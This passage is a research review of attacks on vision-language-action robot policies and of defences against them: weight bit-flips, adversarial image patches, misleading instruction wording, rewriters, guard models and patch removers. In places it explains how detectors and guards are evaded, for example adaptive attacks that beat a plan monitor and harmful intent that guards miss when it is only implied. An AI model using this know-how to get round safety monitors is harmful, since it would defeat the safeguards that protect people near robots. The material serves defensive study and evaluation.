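Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked the stored weights instead of the camera image. They flipped individual bits, which an attacker might do by exploiting faults in the computer's memory. Between one and five well-chosen flips made OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT fail completely in simulation, whereas π0 took about 100 and π0.5 about 300. Hundreds of random flips did little harm. Flow matching may be one reason π0 and π0.5 withstood more of the chosen flips, but they also differ from the OpenVLA policies in other ways.

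The number of bit flips needed to stop π0 depends heavily on how the attacker chooses the bits. With one natural method, π0 still completed 76.7% of its tasks after 1,000 flips, because the method's gradient is zero at the unaltered weights and the search has no direction to follow. A second method needed about 1,000 flips to stop π0 completely, and the team's final method needed about 100. A tester who had tried only the first method would have thought π0 close to immune. On a real arm, a π0.5 model succeeded in 14 of 20 runs with its original weights, in none after 100 chosen changes, and in 16 after 100 random changes. The team made these changes directly in software, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could produce them through memory faults.

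### Policies that reason before acting

Some policies do extra computation between seeing the scene and choosing an action. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) uses three policies to test whether this extra computation helps a policy recover from a disturbed image. OpenVLA-OFT computes its actions in a single pass. DeepThinkVLA first generates a plan in words. RD-VLA passes its internal vectors through the same layers 12 times without generating text.

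Each result in the table covers 600 simulated runs across the four LIBERO suites. The sensor noise is heavy, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the full brightness range. The two white-box attacks change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One uses the gradient once, and the stronger one refines the change over several rounds.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
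| Reasoning | none | written | hidden loop |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 3 billion | 0.5 billion |
| VLM it was built from | Prismatic | PaliGemma | Prismatic |
| Success without disturbance | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Success under sensor noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| Success under one-round attack | 83.5% | 55.8% | not tested |
| Success under stronger attack | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

RD-VLA is clearly the weakest of the three. Light noise hardly affected it, but its success fell steadily as the noise increased, and it completed no tasks on the Object suite at the noise level shown. The difference between the other two under noise is small enough to be chance.

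OpenVLA-OFT looks much sturdier than DeepThinkVLA when the attacker uses the gradient once, but much weaker when the attacker refines the change over several rounds. Someone who tested only the one-round attack would have picked the wrong policy. DeepThinkVLA's 49.8% may also be too favourable. Trinh and colleagues held its written plan fixed when they computed the one-round attack, although the policy writes a new plan when it receives the altered image. If they did the same for the stronger attack, an attacker who accounted for the changing plan might do more damage.

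Noise in the motor commands affected all three policies similarly. At a standard deviation of 0.1, they still completed 76% to 87% of tasks, but at 0.5 they completed less than 9%. Guo and colleagues, however, reported that π0 failed completely at a noise level of 0.1. Trinh and colleagues did not add noise to the gripper command, which may explain part of the difference.

### Does the loop amplify the disturbance?

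RD-VLA may be more vulnerable because each pass through its loop slightly enlarges the error. If every pass multiplies the error by L, K passes multiply it by L^K. Under noise, RD-VLA's actions changed 8.22 times as much as OpenVLA-OFT's. If 12 passes caused this whole difference, L would be the twelfth root of 8.22, or about 1.19. Going from 8 passes to 12 should then roughly double the effect of a disturbance.

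Trinh and colleagues tested this prediction by changing the number of passes while the policy was running. They measured amplification as the average change in the action divided by the size of the change in the image.

| Passes | Success without attack | Success under attack | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0% | 48.7 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0% | 48.7 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0% | 49.0 |

Amplification rose by only 0.5% between 8 and 12 passes. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weakness is built into the architecture and doesn't accumulate from pass to pass. They suspect it comes from the image encoder and the stable state the loop settles into.

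However, the attack in this test may have been too strong to show any accumulation. When the team halved the permitted change to the image, RD-VLA's actions changed almost as much as before (1.51 instead of 1.54). Its output was evidently already about as wrong as the attack could make it, so four more passes could hardly make it worse. Halving the image change also nearly doubles the amplification figure, to about 96, because that figure is the change in the actions divided by the change in the image. Repeating the test with mild noise, which lowers RD-VLA's success without destroying it, would be more informative.

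It is also unclear whether the loop causes the weakness. RD-VLA has half a billion parameters, a fourteenth as many as OpenVLA-OFT, and the study includes only one policy of each type. Trinh and colleagues argue that size can't be the explanation, because DeepThinkVLA is smaller than OpenVLA-OFT but no weaker under noise. This comparison shows only that size doesn't explain the small difference between those two policies. A model as small as RD-VLA might still be fragile for reasons unrelated to the loop.

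Results on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark of Fei and colleagues, make this more likely. With reworded instructions, RD-VLA completed 25.4% of tasks, compared with 85.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 72.5% for DeepThinkVLA. With new background textures, it completed only 12.1%. A policy that handles many kinds of change poorly may have learned less general skills. Training a version of RD-VLA without the loop, at the same size and on the same data, would help distinguish between these explanations.

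### What written reasoning adds

DeepThinkVLA allows a more direct test because its reasoning can be switched off without changing anything else. Under sensor noise, it completed 92.7% of tasks when it wrote a plan and 91.2% when the plan was empty. The difference isn't statistically significant, and analysis by Trinh and colleagues suggests that any real effect is smaller than five percentage points. DeepThinkVLA's tolerance of noise therefore seems to come from some other part of the policy. The team did not repeat this test under the stronger attack, so DeepThinkVLA's lead over OpenVLA-OFT there could come from the written plan, the different VLM or the way it encodes actions.

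The plan also seems to have limited control over the arm. When the team replaced the object named in the plan with a random one, the robot still completed 87.0% of its original tasks. Shuffling the plan's words had no harmful effect. This may be another visual shortcut, with the policy relying on the scene instead of its plan.

Defenders can monitor a written plan for signs of an attack. Trinh and colleagues built a detector that checks whether the plan fits the task and the robot's actions. Its score measures how well it separates attacked runs from normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.996 against crude changes to the plan, but only 0.493 once the attacker knew how it worked. It was also poor at detecting changes to the camera image, scoring between 0.46 and 0.69 even when the attacker didn't try to evade it. This is probably because a disturbed image alters the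 plan and the actions together, so they still agree.

Combining this check with a second one, which looks for unusual actions, did not raise the success rate under attack. It couldn't have, because the combined monitor stops the robot whenever it raises an alarm, and Trinh and colleagues count a stopped run as a failure. A fairer measure would be how many harmful movements it prevents for each useful task it interrupts. With both checks weighted equally, the monitor raised an alarm in only 27.7% of attacked runs, and it also did so in 8.5% of normal ones.

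## Can an unchanged policy be protected by rewriting its instructions?

The owner of a finished policy can change the text that reaches it, even though changing its action head or reasoning step is difficult. A rewriter is a language model that rewords each user request into language the policy handles well, without changing the policy's weights. In simulation, this recovers part of the success that policies lose when the wording is unfamiliar. It is much less clear whether a rewriter would stop a deliberate attack, because nobody seems to have tested one against an attacker who knew about it.

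### How much one word can matter

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) measured in simulation how rewording an instruction changes a policy's success rate. On one LIBERO task, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials with the instruction "switch on the stove" and in 2% with "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's success rate by 56 points and π0's by 19. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised π0's by 44 points, so it seems to react to tokens more than to words. This version of π0 had already been fine-tuned on reworded instructions to make it less sensitive to wording.

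Some of these effects are hard to turn into a rule. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's score by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

Sensitivity to wording is concentrated in tasks the policy was fine-tuned on. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of wordings on π0.5. On fine-tuned tasks, success rates differed significantly and by at least 18 points in 44% of pairs, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is roughly what chance would produce. Convoluted wording lowered success from 97% to 47% on fine-tuned tasks, but only from 52% to 48% on the others.

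Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, offer a possible reason why rewording an instruction can make a policy fail. In their tests, the language backbone preserved information about the right task when the wording changed, but the action layers mishandled it. They address this by changing the architecture, whereas rewriting the instructions leaves the fault in place and tries to avoid the wording that triggers it.

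### From scored phrasings to rules

The method of Watts and Cui has three stages. In the first, they collect many phrasings of a set of practice tasks and score each one. For the eight practice tasks in the simulator, the score is the policy's success rate over 36 runs. Another 208 tasks exist only as recordings of real robots, so their score is the gap between the policy's gripper command and the recorded one. This substitute is rough, with a correlation of 0.54 with actual success. The paper's total of 228 practice tasks is probably a mistake, since it would include the twelve test tasks, and the paper also states that no test task contributed.

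In the second stage, a language model condenses the scored phrasings into 10 to 20 rules. One rule keeps "plate" and forbids "dish", another keeps "coke" and forbids "cola" and "soda", and a third replaces "onto" with "on".

The last stage rewrites each new request once, before the robot moves. Suppose that a user asks π0.5 to "put the bowl onto the hot plate". This example is invented, but it uses substitutions from the published rules:

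| Step | Available information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A vision-language model interprets the request | request, camera image | the object is the bowl, and "hot plate" means the stove |
| The rewriter replaces "hot plate" | request, interpretation, rules | "put the bowl onto the stove" |
| The rewriter replaces "onto" | the same | "put the bowl on the stove" |
| π0.5 acts | new instruction, camera images | the same instruction at every step |

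The final text matches one of the ten instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite word for word. Interpretation takes about 2.5 seconds and rewriting takes between 1 and 17 seconds, depending on the model. After that, the robot runs at its normal speed.

### What the rules gained

Watts and Cui tested the rules on π0 with twelve tasks that were not used to write the rules. The requests came from language models and from people who had watched a video of each task. The ranges cover three rewriting models, and the gains in points are calculated from the published relative gains.

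| Requests | Success without rewriting | Relative gain | Gain in points | Relative gain over rewriting without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted, model-written | 24.5% | 24–27% | 6.0–6.5 | 23–29% |
| Written by people | 23.0% | 20–25% | 4.7–5.8 | 6–11% |
| Natural, model-written | 26.0% | 16–21% | 4.2–5.3 | 5–7% |

The headline gain of 16 to 27% therefore means that success rises from about a quarter of runs to about 30%, so the robot still fails most of the time. For naturally worded requests, much of the gain comes from rewriting itself, and the rules add little. When the request already had the standard wording, however, a rewriter without the rules lowered success from 36.1% to 30.5%, although this test had only one request per task.

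On LIBERO, rules written for π0.5 raised success on fine-tuned tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%, which removes about two thirds of the failures. They had no effect on other tasks. Replacing a few problem words seems to account for most of the gain. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 points on about nine of the 200 test phrasings. If all nine were among the 100 phrasings for fine-tuned tasks, this substitution alone would account for about 4 of the 4.2 points.

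### Clumsy wording and deliberate attacks

Watts and Cui call their convoluted requests "adversarial", but they did not search for text that would make the policy fail. SABER's attacker did search for such text, as did the attacker who redirected robots with small misspellings. The results on convoluted wording are therefore little evidence about either of those attacks.

The closest evidence comes from text-cleaning tests by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, in which correcting spelling stopped about two thirds of the optimised misspellings. Removing punctuation lowered the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 58.3%, while standardising special characters lowered it only to 92.4%. A language model would presumably correct spelling at least as well as a spelling checker. But the tests didn't include an attacker who designed text to survive the cleaning. The 2024 trial of a GPT-based agent that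 restored VIMA's prompts has the same limitation.

An attacker who knew about the rewriter would look for a request that seems innocent to the user but changes meaning when rewritten. Since the rewriter is a language model, it might also follow a command hidden in the request. In the pipeline of Watts and Cui, the model that interprets the request also receives the camera image, so a printed sign could mislead it, as signs have misled robot planners. The rewriter would then pass the mistake on as a clean instruction. Adding a rewriter could therefore give signs more influence over an end-to-end policy, though no experiment has tested this.

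Rewriters can change an instruction's meaning even when nobody attacks them. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight model-written versions of a request to put a squash on a patterned cloth, and three of them replace the cloth with a plate. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one author checked 240 paraphrases that a language model had approved as equivalent and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. That rate may be too high because it rests on one person's strict reading, but a robot's owner would be unlikely to accept even a tenth of it.

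One advantage of explicit rules is that the owner can read them and delete a bad one. The owner could also have ordinary software apply the simple substitutions, which would give a language model fewer chances to depart from the rules. That would probably work well for "hot plate" but badly for a long, rambling request.

### Choosing among several phrasings

A system can try several rewrites of an instruction and choose among the resulting actions. CoVer, built by Kwok and colleagues, prepares eight phrasings before the task starts. For every action chunk, the policy then generates five candidate actions per phrasing, 40 in all. A separately trained model, the verifier, scores how well each action fits the scene and the user's original request. CoVer picks the phrasing with the highest average score, then the highest-scoring action for that phrasing.

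Kwok and colleagues report that π0's success rate in simulation rose from 41.5% to 57.0% on four familiar tasks and from 29.7% to 61.0% on three tasks with unfamiliar objects. On two real-robot tasks, it rose by 30 and 60 percentage points. Using one random phrasing without the verifier did not help overall, and it lowered success on a block-stacking task from 17% to 1%.

CoVer lowered success when Watts and Cui ran it on their own twelve tasks, from 24.5% to 21.6% with convoluted requests and from 26.0% to 22.8% with natural ones. They used a version of π0 trained on reworded instructions, but CoVer had also helped such a version in the original study, so that doesn't explain the conflict. The two teams tested different tasks and used different models to write the phrasings. The cause is still unknown, so CoVer's gains may not carry over to a new set of tasks.

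The verifier compares actions with the request as received. If an attacker has changed the request, an action that fits it well may be the wrong one.

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, trained a model that updates the instruction while the robot works. In one test, a person took a correctly placed cube out of its basket. With a fixed instruction, π0.5 put the cube into the wrong basket, but with an updated instruction it returned the cube to the correct one. Across many simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 75.0% of the time when the instruction was updated as it worked, compared with 71.3% when the instruction was rewritten only once, at the start.

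Their system also predicts whether rewriting will help, and keeps the original instruction if not. Jeong and colleagues set the threshold using cases in which rewriting had done harm, so that

P(system rewrites | rewriting does harm) ≤ α

With α set to 10%, the share of harmful cases in which the system rewrote anyway fell from 38.9% to 9.3% in simulation and from 61.1% to 2.2% on a real robot arm. This is a sensible safeguard against ordinary mistakes, but the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can choose cases that don't.

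These methods differ a good deal in their cost:

| Method | Before the task | While the robot acts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (Watts and Cui) | about 4–20 seconds | nothing extra |
| CoVer (Kwok and colleagues) | about 11 seconds | 40 candidate actions per chunk |
| Updated instructions (Jeong and colleagues) | one prediction of whether rewriting will help | a new instruction from a four-billion-parameter model at each replanning step |

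With π0.5 on a fast consumer graphics card, CoVer took 63 milliseconds for one candidate, 453 for 16 and 873 for 32. At that rate, 40 candidates would take about 1.1 seconds, which is too slow for a policy that replans every second. Running the policy takes nearly all of this time, and the verifier adds only about 8 milliseconds.

### Why agreement is not reliability

An approach that takes less compute is to drop the verifier and choose the action that several phrasings of the instruction lead to. Language models often answer questions more accurately when software samples several answers and takes the majority. Li, Tan and colleagues tested the equivalent for robots by querying the policy with several phrasings and executing the action closest to all the others.

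Their explanation of the results separates two kinds of error. Let a* be a correct action, and let phrasing k produce a* + b_k + ε_k, where b_k is the lasting bias due to that phrasing and ε_k is random noise. The expected squared error of the average over K phrasings is

‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖²

Using more phrasings shrinks the second term, but the first term shrinks only if the biases cancel. Suppose the correct action is 1 and three unfamiliar phrasings produce 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41. These actions differ by at most 0.02, but each is about 0.6 too low.

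The original OpenVLA behaved much like this on LIBERO's Spatial suite:

| Source of the executed action | Success |
|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Agreement among three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Agreement among three paraphrases and the training instruction | 68.8% |

Agreement recovered little of the loss, and adding paraphrases to the training instruction gave worse results than using that instruction alone. Using four phrasings also took 2.98 times as long as using one. The losses remained when the team counted only runs with a single paraphrase that their annotator had judged equivalent. But OpenVLA is an extreme case. With one paraphrase on the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points and π0.5 lost only 7.2.

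If a policy chooses different actions for different phrasings of an instruction, that disagreement might still serve as a warning. In a scene with an added mug, it predicted failure from the first decision, but only slightly better than guessing (a score of about 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5). An attack that pushes the policy towards the same wrong action under every phrasing would produce no disagreement.

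Li, Tan and colleagues removed most of OpenVLA's sensitivity with about an hour of further training on paraphrases. An owner who can retrain should probably do that first.

### When the policy doesn't use the words

Rewriting can only help to the extent that the policy relies on its instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues measured this by giving a policy the instruction for a different task and counting how often it still completed the original one:

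language share = (success with right instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with right instruction

For OpenVLA-OFT, the share was 100% on the Goal suite but 2% on Object, where the robot fetched the original item 96% of the time when asked for a different one. Better wording can't fix such a visual shortcut. For π0.5, the share ranged from 27% on Spatial to 100% on Goal.

A policy may still respond to language even if rewriting its instructions brings no gain. The rules didn't help π0.5 on tasks outside its fine-tuning, but a search for the best wording of each task raised success there from 52% to 66%, so the rules missed some useful wordings.

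### Filtering and confirming requests

A rewriter makes a request easier for the policy to carry out, whether or not the robot should do it. Filters are meant to catch the requests it shouldn't carry out. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested three guards, which are language models that flag harmful text, on ordinary kitchen tasks that came with a reason. For example, turning on the stove is harmless if somebody is about to cook, but not if the purpose is to burn a cat that likes to sit there.

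| Reason given | π0.5 completes the task | Guards flag the request | People see harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97.1% | 0% | 10% |
| Harm implied | 95.4% | 0–6% | 82% |
| Harm stated as a fact | 96.6% | 0–33% | 96% |
| Harm announced as the aim | 95.4% | 92–98% | 100% |

The guards react mainly to blunt wording. Adjusting them to robot instructions helped, but they also flagged some harmless instructions. When false alarms were held to 1% to 3% of harmless instructions, 50% to 90% of the runs where harm was only implied still went ahead unflagged. Allowing false alarms on about 10% lowered this to between 13% and 62%. The study covers five simulated tasks, so the exact rates may not generalise.

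These results also suggest that the guard should check the original text before the rewriter changes it, because shortening a request to "turn on the stove" deletes the only evidence of harm. OpenVLA-OFT failed all 560 runs in which the request included a reason, harmless or harmful, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. A rewriter would presumably restore its success on both kinds of request.

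A guard is also unlikely to notice a misspelled destination, because it contains nothing harmful. The user's device could sign each request cryptographically, so that the robot could check where the request came from and reject any text that changed on the way. This wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the user's device or account.

The robot could also confirm the task with the user before it moves. The system should name the object and the destination in its own words, because if it only read back the received text, a good misspelling would still look like the right command and the user would approve it. It should then build the policy's instruction from the version the user approves. This would catch a rewriter that had changed a cloth into a plate. It would also help where automatic matching fails. Matching requests to a list of approved tasks worked well against small misspellings,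 but Li, Tan and colleagues found that it chose the wrong task for a quarter of the Spatial instructions with a changed sentence structure.

Signing and confirmation have only been proposed for these policies. None of the studies here measured how many attacks either defence would stop or how soon users would start approving everything. Li, Tan and colleagues planned for the robot to ask for help when phrasings disagreed, but their software only logged the disagreement and let the robot continue.

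## Can misleading image regions be removed before the policy sees them?

Owners can clean a trained policy's camera images in much the same way as its instructions. Software finds a suspect region, covers or repaints it, and passes the edited image to the unchanged policy. In simulation, a policy that failed every task under attack completed about half of them with this defence.

Software that removes misleading image regions may miss the attacker's patch, or it may erase something the robot needs, such as the handle it is about to grasp. Treating more regions as suspicious reduces misses but causes more needless erasures. If the attacker puts the patch on the gripper or the target object, covering the patch also hides what is under it.

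### Compression and blur

The simplest filters alter the whole image without first locating a patch. JPEG compression discards fine detail and blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so both should weaken a pattern that depends on exact pixel colours.

JPEG compression and blurring barely helped in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), which attacks OpenVLA with patches computed from only the opening frames of a task. OpenVLA failed 81.0% of tasks with no filter, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with blurring.

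Strong compression did much better against DRIFT, the patch aimed at the first step of flow matching. DRIFT's small patch may depend on finer detail than the patches in the other study, but this is conjecture. At the two mildest of the five settings that Tae and Lee tried, DRIFT still made 75% to 100% of tasks fail on the Spatial and Object suites and 38% to 94% on Goal. π0 normally completed at least 87% of tasks on every suite, but with compression and no patch, its success rate fell as low as 71% in one combination of suite and setting. An attacker who planned for the compression recovered part of the lost effect.

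### Searching for regions that look wrong

Computer vision researchers have built more selective tools for image classifiers and object detectors. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) tested how well several of these tools distinguish attacked camera frames from clean ones. In the scores below, 1 is again perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

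| Tool | What it looks for | EDPA patch, OpenVLA | EDPA patch, π0 | Picture of a second robot arm, OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | unusually varied pixels | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.501 |
| LGS | sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 0.445 | 0.765 | 0.502 |
| ARMOR | regions that draw unusual attention | 0.851 | 0.513 | 0.509 |

Jedi detected computed patches very well. LGS did slightly worse than random guessing on OpenVLA, probably because patches computed for OpenVLA look smoother than those computed for π0. None of the three could detect a picture of a second robot arm, even though it lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 7% or less on every suite. Wang, Xu and Li's own detector, which checks the camera image against the robot's joint sensors, scored 0.974 on this picture.

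Attackers can also make a computed patch look ordinary. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses an image generator to produce patches with smoother textures and less visible edges. Patches made with access to OpenVLA's weights caused it to fail every simulated task, compared with a 39.5% failure rate when the patch was an ordinary picture. Tools that search for odd textures would presumably miss more of these patches.

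Even if a tool finds every patch, the robot may still fail its task, because the policy has to act on the repaired image. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) weakens the patch's effects inside the policy instead of repairing the image.

### BYOVLA: does the region change the action?

BYOVLA selects image regions by their effect on the robot's actions. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar built it to deal with ordinary clutter, such as fruit and towels around the object the robot should pick up (*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, 2024).

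Before the robot moves, a vision-language model (GPT-4o) receives the instruction and the first camera image, and lists the objects and background areas that don't matter for the task. A segmentation model then outlines them. BYOVLA blurs each listed object in turn, or adds noise to each background area, and runs the policy on the altered image. If a is the planned movement for the original image and ã the one for the altered image, the region's influence is

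Δ = average of ‖a − ã‖ over the action chunk

If Δ exceeds two millimetres for an object, BYOVLA uses an image editor to paint the object out. If it exceeds one millimetre for a background area, BYOVLA recolours the area until its influence falls below that limit. In one run, where the robot had to put a carrot on a plate, BYOVLA painted out a towel, an orange and a donut but left a knife and a cup, which had little influence.

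In tests on a real robot arm, clutter lowered the success rate of Octo, a small robot policy, by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it to its normal level of about 67%. With OpenVLA, clutter lowered success from 100% to about 60%, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of the lost points. Most tests had only 15 trials per method, so this last gain amounts to three or four more successful runs.

Painting out everything on GPT-4o's list worked about as well with OpenVLA but worse with Octo. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training images usually contained clutter, so an emptied table with traces of editing looked less familiar than a messy one. Erasing an object can therefore hurt performance even when the object is irrelevant to the task.

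The GPT-4o query takes up to three seconds, and the remaining steps take about two. Octo alone can run 13 times a second. The team usually chose the regions only once, at the start. This was enough because nothing else in the scene moved, but it would miss a patch that came into view later.

BYOVLA needs no access to the policy's weights, and it should catch a patch lying on the table, since the patch is irrelevant to the task but influences the policy. However, Hancock and colleagues did not test it against attacks. GPT-4o must first list the patch as irrelevant, and it often overlooked some of the pan lids in the OpenVLA scene. It would probably never list a pattern on the gripper or the target object. The influence test could also miss a patch that works almost as well when blurred, because blurring it would hardly change the action.

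### RECLAIM: where to look, what to repaint, when to check again

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own responses to find and repair patches. It needs no training or second vision model, but it does need the policy's attention weights and the probabilities of its action tokens, so it can't protect a policy accessed through a remote service.

RECLAIM starts by looking for regions that hold the policy's attention. For each part of the image, it tracks the share of attention over successive checks and computes

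steadiness = mean share / standard deviation of the share

A patch that stays in view tends to score highly, but so does the robot's arm. RECLAIM therefore uses the joint angles and the camera's position to calculate where the arm and gripper should appear. It then multiplies the scores by e^(−G), where G is 0 outside the robot and at most 1 on it, which reduces the arm's score to as little as 37% of its original value. RECLAIM marks up to five of the remaining high-scoring regions as suspect.

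The next step is to choose a repair. RECLAIM tries nine edits on each suspect region, including blending it with grey, blurring it and filling it in from its surroundings, and runs the policy on the results. An edit qualifies only if it draws enough attention away from the region. A different kind of edit to the same region must also produce a similar pattern of attention over the rest of the image. RECLAIM ranks the edits that qualify by

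J = r + 0.3 × ΔH / (s + |ΔH|)

Here r is the fraction by which attention to the region falls, ΔH is the reduction in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and s is the usual size of such changes on normal images. The second term always lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the fall in attention counts most. Suppose one edit lowers a region's share of attention from 30% to 6% (r = 0.8) without changing the uncertainty, and another lowers it only to 12% (r = 0.6). The second edit scores higher only if it reduces uncertainty by more than twice the usual amount. If no edit qualifies, the policy receives the original image.

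RECLAIM repeats the full check every 20 control steps, each time comparing up to three earlier repairs with the new ones. Between checks, it keeps the chosen repair unless the arm moves into the repaired region or the policy's output stops being a usable action.

The main test used OpenVLA on LIBERO with UADA patches digitally pasted into the background. Success rose from 0.0% to 52.9%. PAD, a general patch remover that finds suspicious areas from their image statistics and paints them black, reached 40.8%. The tests also included two harmless patches, a grey square and a scrambled version of the attack pattern:

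| Camera image | All suites, no defence | All suites, RECLAIM | Long suite, no defence | Long suite, RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| Scrambled pattern | 69.6% | 61.3% | 43.3% | 18.3% |
| UADA patch | 0.0% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 38.3% |

On clean images, RECLAIM lowers the success rate only slightly overall, but by 20 points on the Long suite, from 10 successes in 20 runs to 6. That drop alone could be chance, but the harmless patches led to losses of 25 points over 60 runs each, so needless erasure is probably a real problem in long tasks. With RECLAIM running, the robot even did better on this suite with an attack patch in view than with a harmless one. Perhaps an attack patch draws so much attention that RECLAIM repairs the right place, whereas without one it sometimes repaints something useful.

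Zhu and colleagues also report that, under attack, the robot succeeded in at least one of six attempts on 95% of tasks. This does not require a high success rate per attempt. A robot that succeeds in only 40% of attempts at every task would be expected to reach the same figure, since 1 − 0.6⁶ is about 0.95.

Locating suspect regions helped little without the later steps. Simply painting them all grey gave a success rate of 7.1%. Running the full check at every control step, but without the memory of earlier repairs, gave 4.2%, probably because the chosen repair kept changing.

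RECLAIM takes 549 milliseconds per control step on average, compared with 265 without a defence and 2,420 for PAD. This average is misleading for a real robot because every twentieth step takes 5.9 seconds, while the others take about as long as they do without a defence. The simulator waits during the long steps, but a real arm would have to stop or keep moving without a new decision.

With the same settings, RECLAIM raised success from 3.3% to 53.8% under EDPA patches, from 8.8% to 38.3% under UPA patches, and from 0.0% to 54.6% under UPA-RFAS, the patch designed to transfer between models. The gain was much smaller for another policy, NORA, which completed 37.1% of tasks under UADA without RECLAIM and 40.1% with it. RECLAIM would need changes to work with the flow-matching version of π0, which has no action-token probabilities.

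Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM only in simulation, without an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the method might place the patch beside the gripper, where attention counts for less, or design a pattern that works without holding attention in one place.

### CertVLA: covering every possible position

CertVLA doesn't need to find the patch. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, assume only that the pattern fits inside a square of P × P pixels in each camera image. Its colours and the method used to compute it don't matter. CertVLA then covers the image with square masks, one at a time. If each mask is M pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, at least one mask hides the whole pattern as long as

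P ≤ M − s + 1

For example, masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart can hide any pattern up to 38 pixels wide.

CertVLA chooses between the masked images by adding a second mask to each and checking how much the action changes. Suppose there are three masks, covering the left, middle and right of the image, and the patch is on the right. The left mask alone leaves the patch visible. Adding the right mask hides it, and if the patch was affecting the robot, the action changes noticeably, so CertVLA rejects the left mask. The right mask already hides the patch, so adding either of the other masks should make little difference. CertVLA accepts the right mask and executes the action computed with that mask alone.

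In general, it accepts mask i if, for every second mask j,

d(A_ij, A_i) ≤ τ × Q_ij

A_i is the action chunk computed with mask i, A_ij is the chunk computed with masks i and j, and d is the average difference between them. Q_ij is close to the largest difference that this pair of masks normally causes on clean images, and τ is a tolerance shared by all pairs.

One of the second masks must hide the patch completely, so an accepted action is always within the tolerance of an action computed without the patch. This certificate holds even if the attacker knows exactly how CertVLA works, as long as the size assumption is true. It doesn't guarantee that the robot completes the task, because the policy may act badly when masks hide part of the scene.

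The table shows results under attack, averaged over the LIBERO suites. The certified rates count only completed tasks in which every action chunk passed the test.

| Policy | Patch: completed | Patch: completed and certified | Textured object: completed | Textured object: completed and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, with extra training | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
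| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

In most other studies, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 complete between 94% and 97% of these tasks without an attack or a defence, so the masks seem to preserve most of their ability. These three policies needed no retraining, only clean episodes for setting Q and τ. OpenVLA needed further training on masked images, so in its case CertVLA isn't an add-on defence. The retrained OpenVLA's 94.0% is also well above the roughly 75% that ordinary OpenVLA completes on clean images, so the extra training must have improved the policy in other ways too.

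Lu, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance so that at least half of unattacked episodes should pass every test. A looser tolerance would let more of them pass, but the certificate would then guarantee less. When no mask passes, the robot executes the best candidate without a certificate. An owner who wanted to rely on the guarantee would have to stop the robot in those cases, and would lose the uncertified successes.

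The high scores with textured objects are slightly worrying. A mask has to hide the object to remove its texture, and certification requires the action to stay almost the same when the object is hidden. Some policies may pass because they have memorised roughly where the object is, as the retrieval account of Grant and colleagues suggests. If so, they might fail when the object is somewhere else. Testing them with moved objects would help settle this conjecture.

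The size assumption is also easy to break. Many of the patches in earlier experiments cover 5% of the image, which is a square 50 pixels wide in a typical 224-pixel image. A guarantee for 38-pixel patches wouldn't cover them. A printed patch also looks larger to the wrist camera as the gripper approaches it. The team found that guarding against larger patches lowered both completion and certification, because it makes the masked policy's task harder.

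Wang, Xu and Li criticise CertVLA for how much computation it needs. One setting that Lu, Peng and colleagues tried uses 64 masks. The policy then has to run 66 times per action chunk even if the first mask passes, and could run more than 4,000 times if many masks nearly pass. Fang and colleagues measured 80 milliseconds per chunk for π0.5, so 66 runs in sequence would take over five seconds. Running them in parallel would help, but probably not enough for a robot that replans every second.

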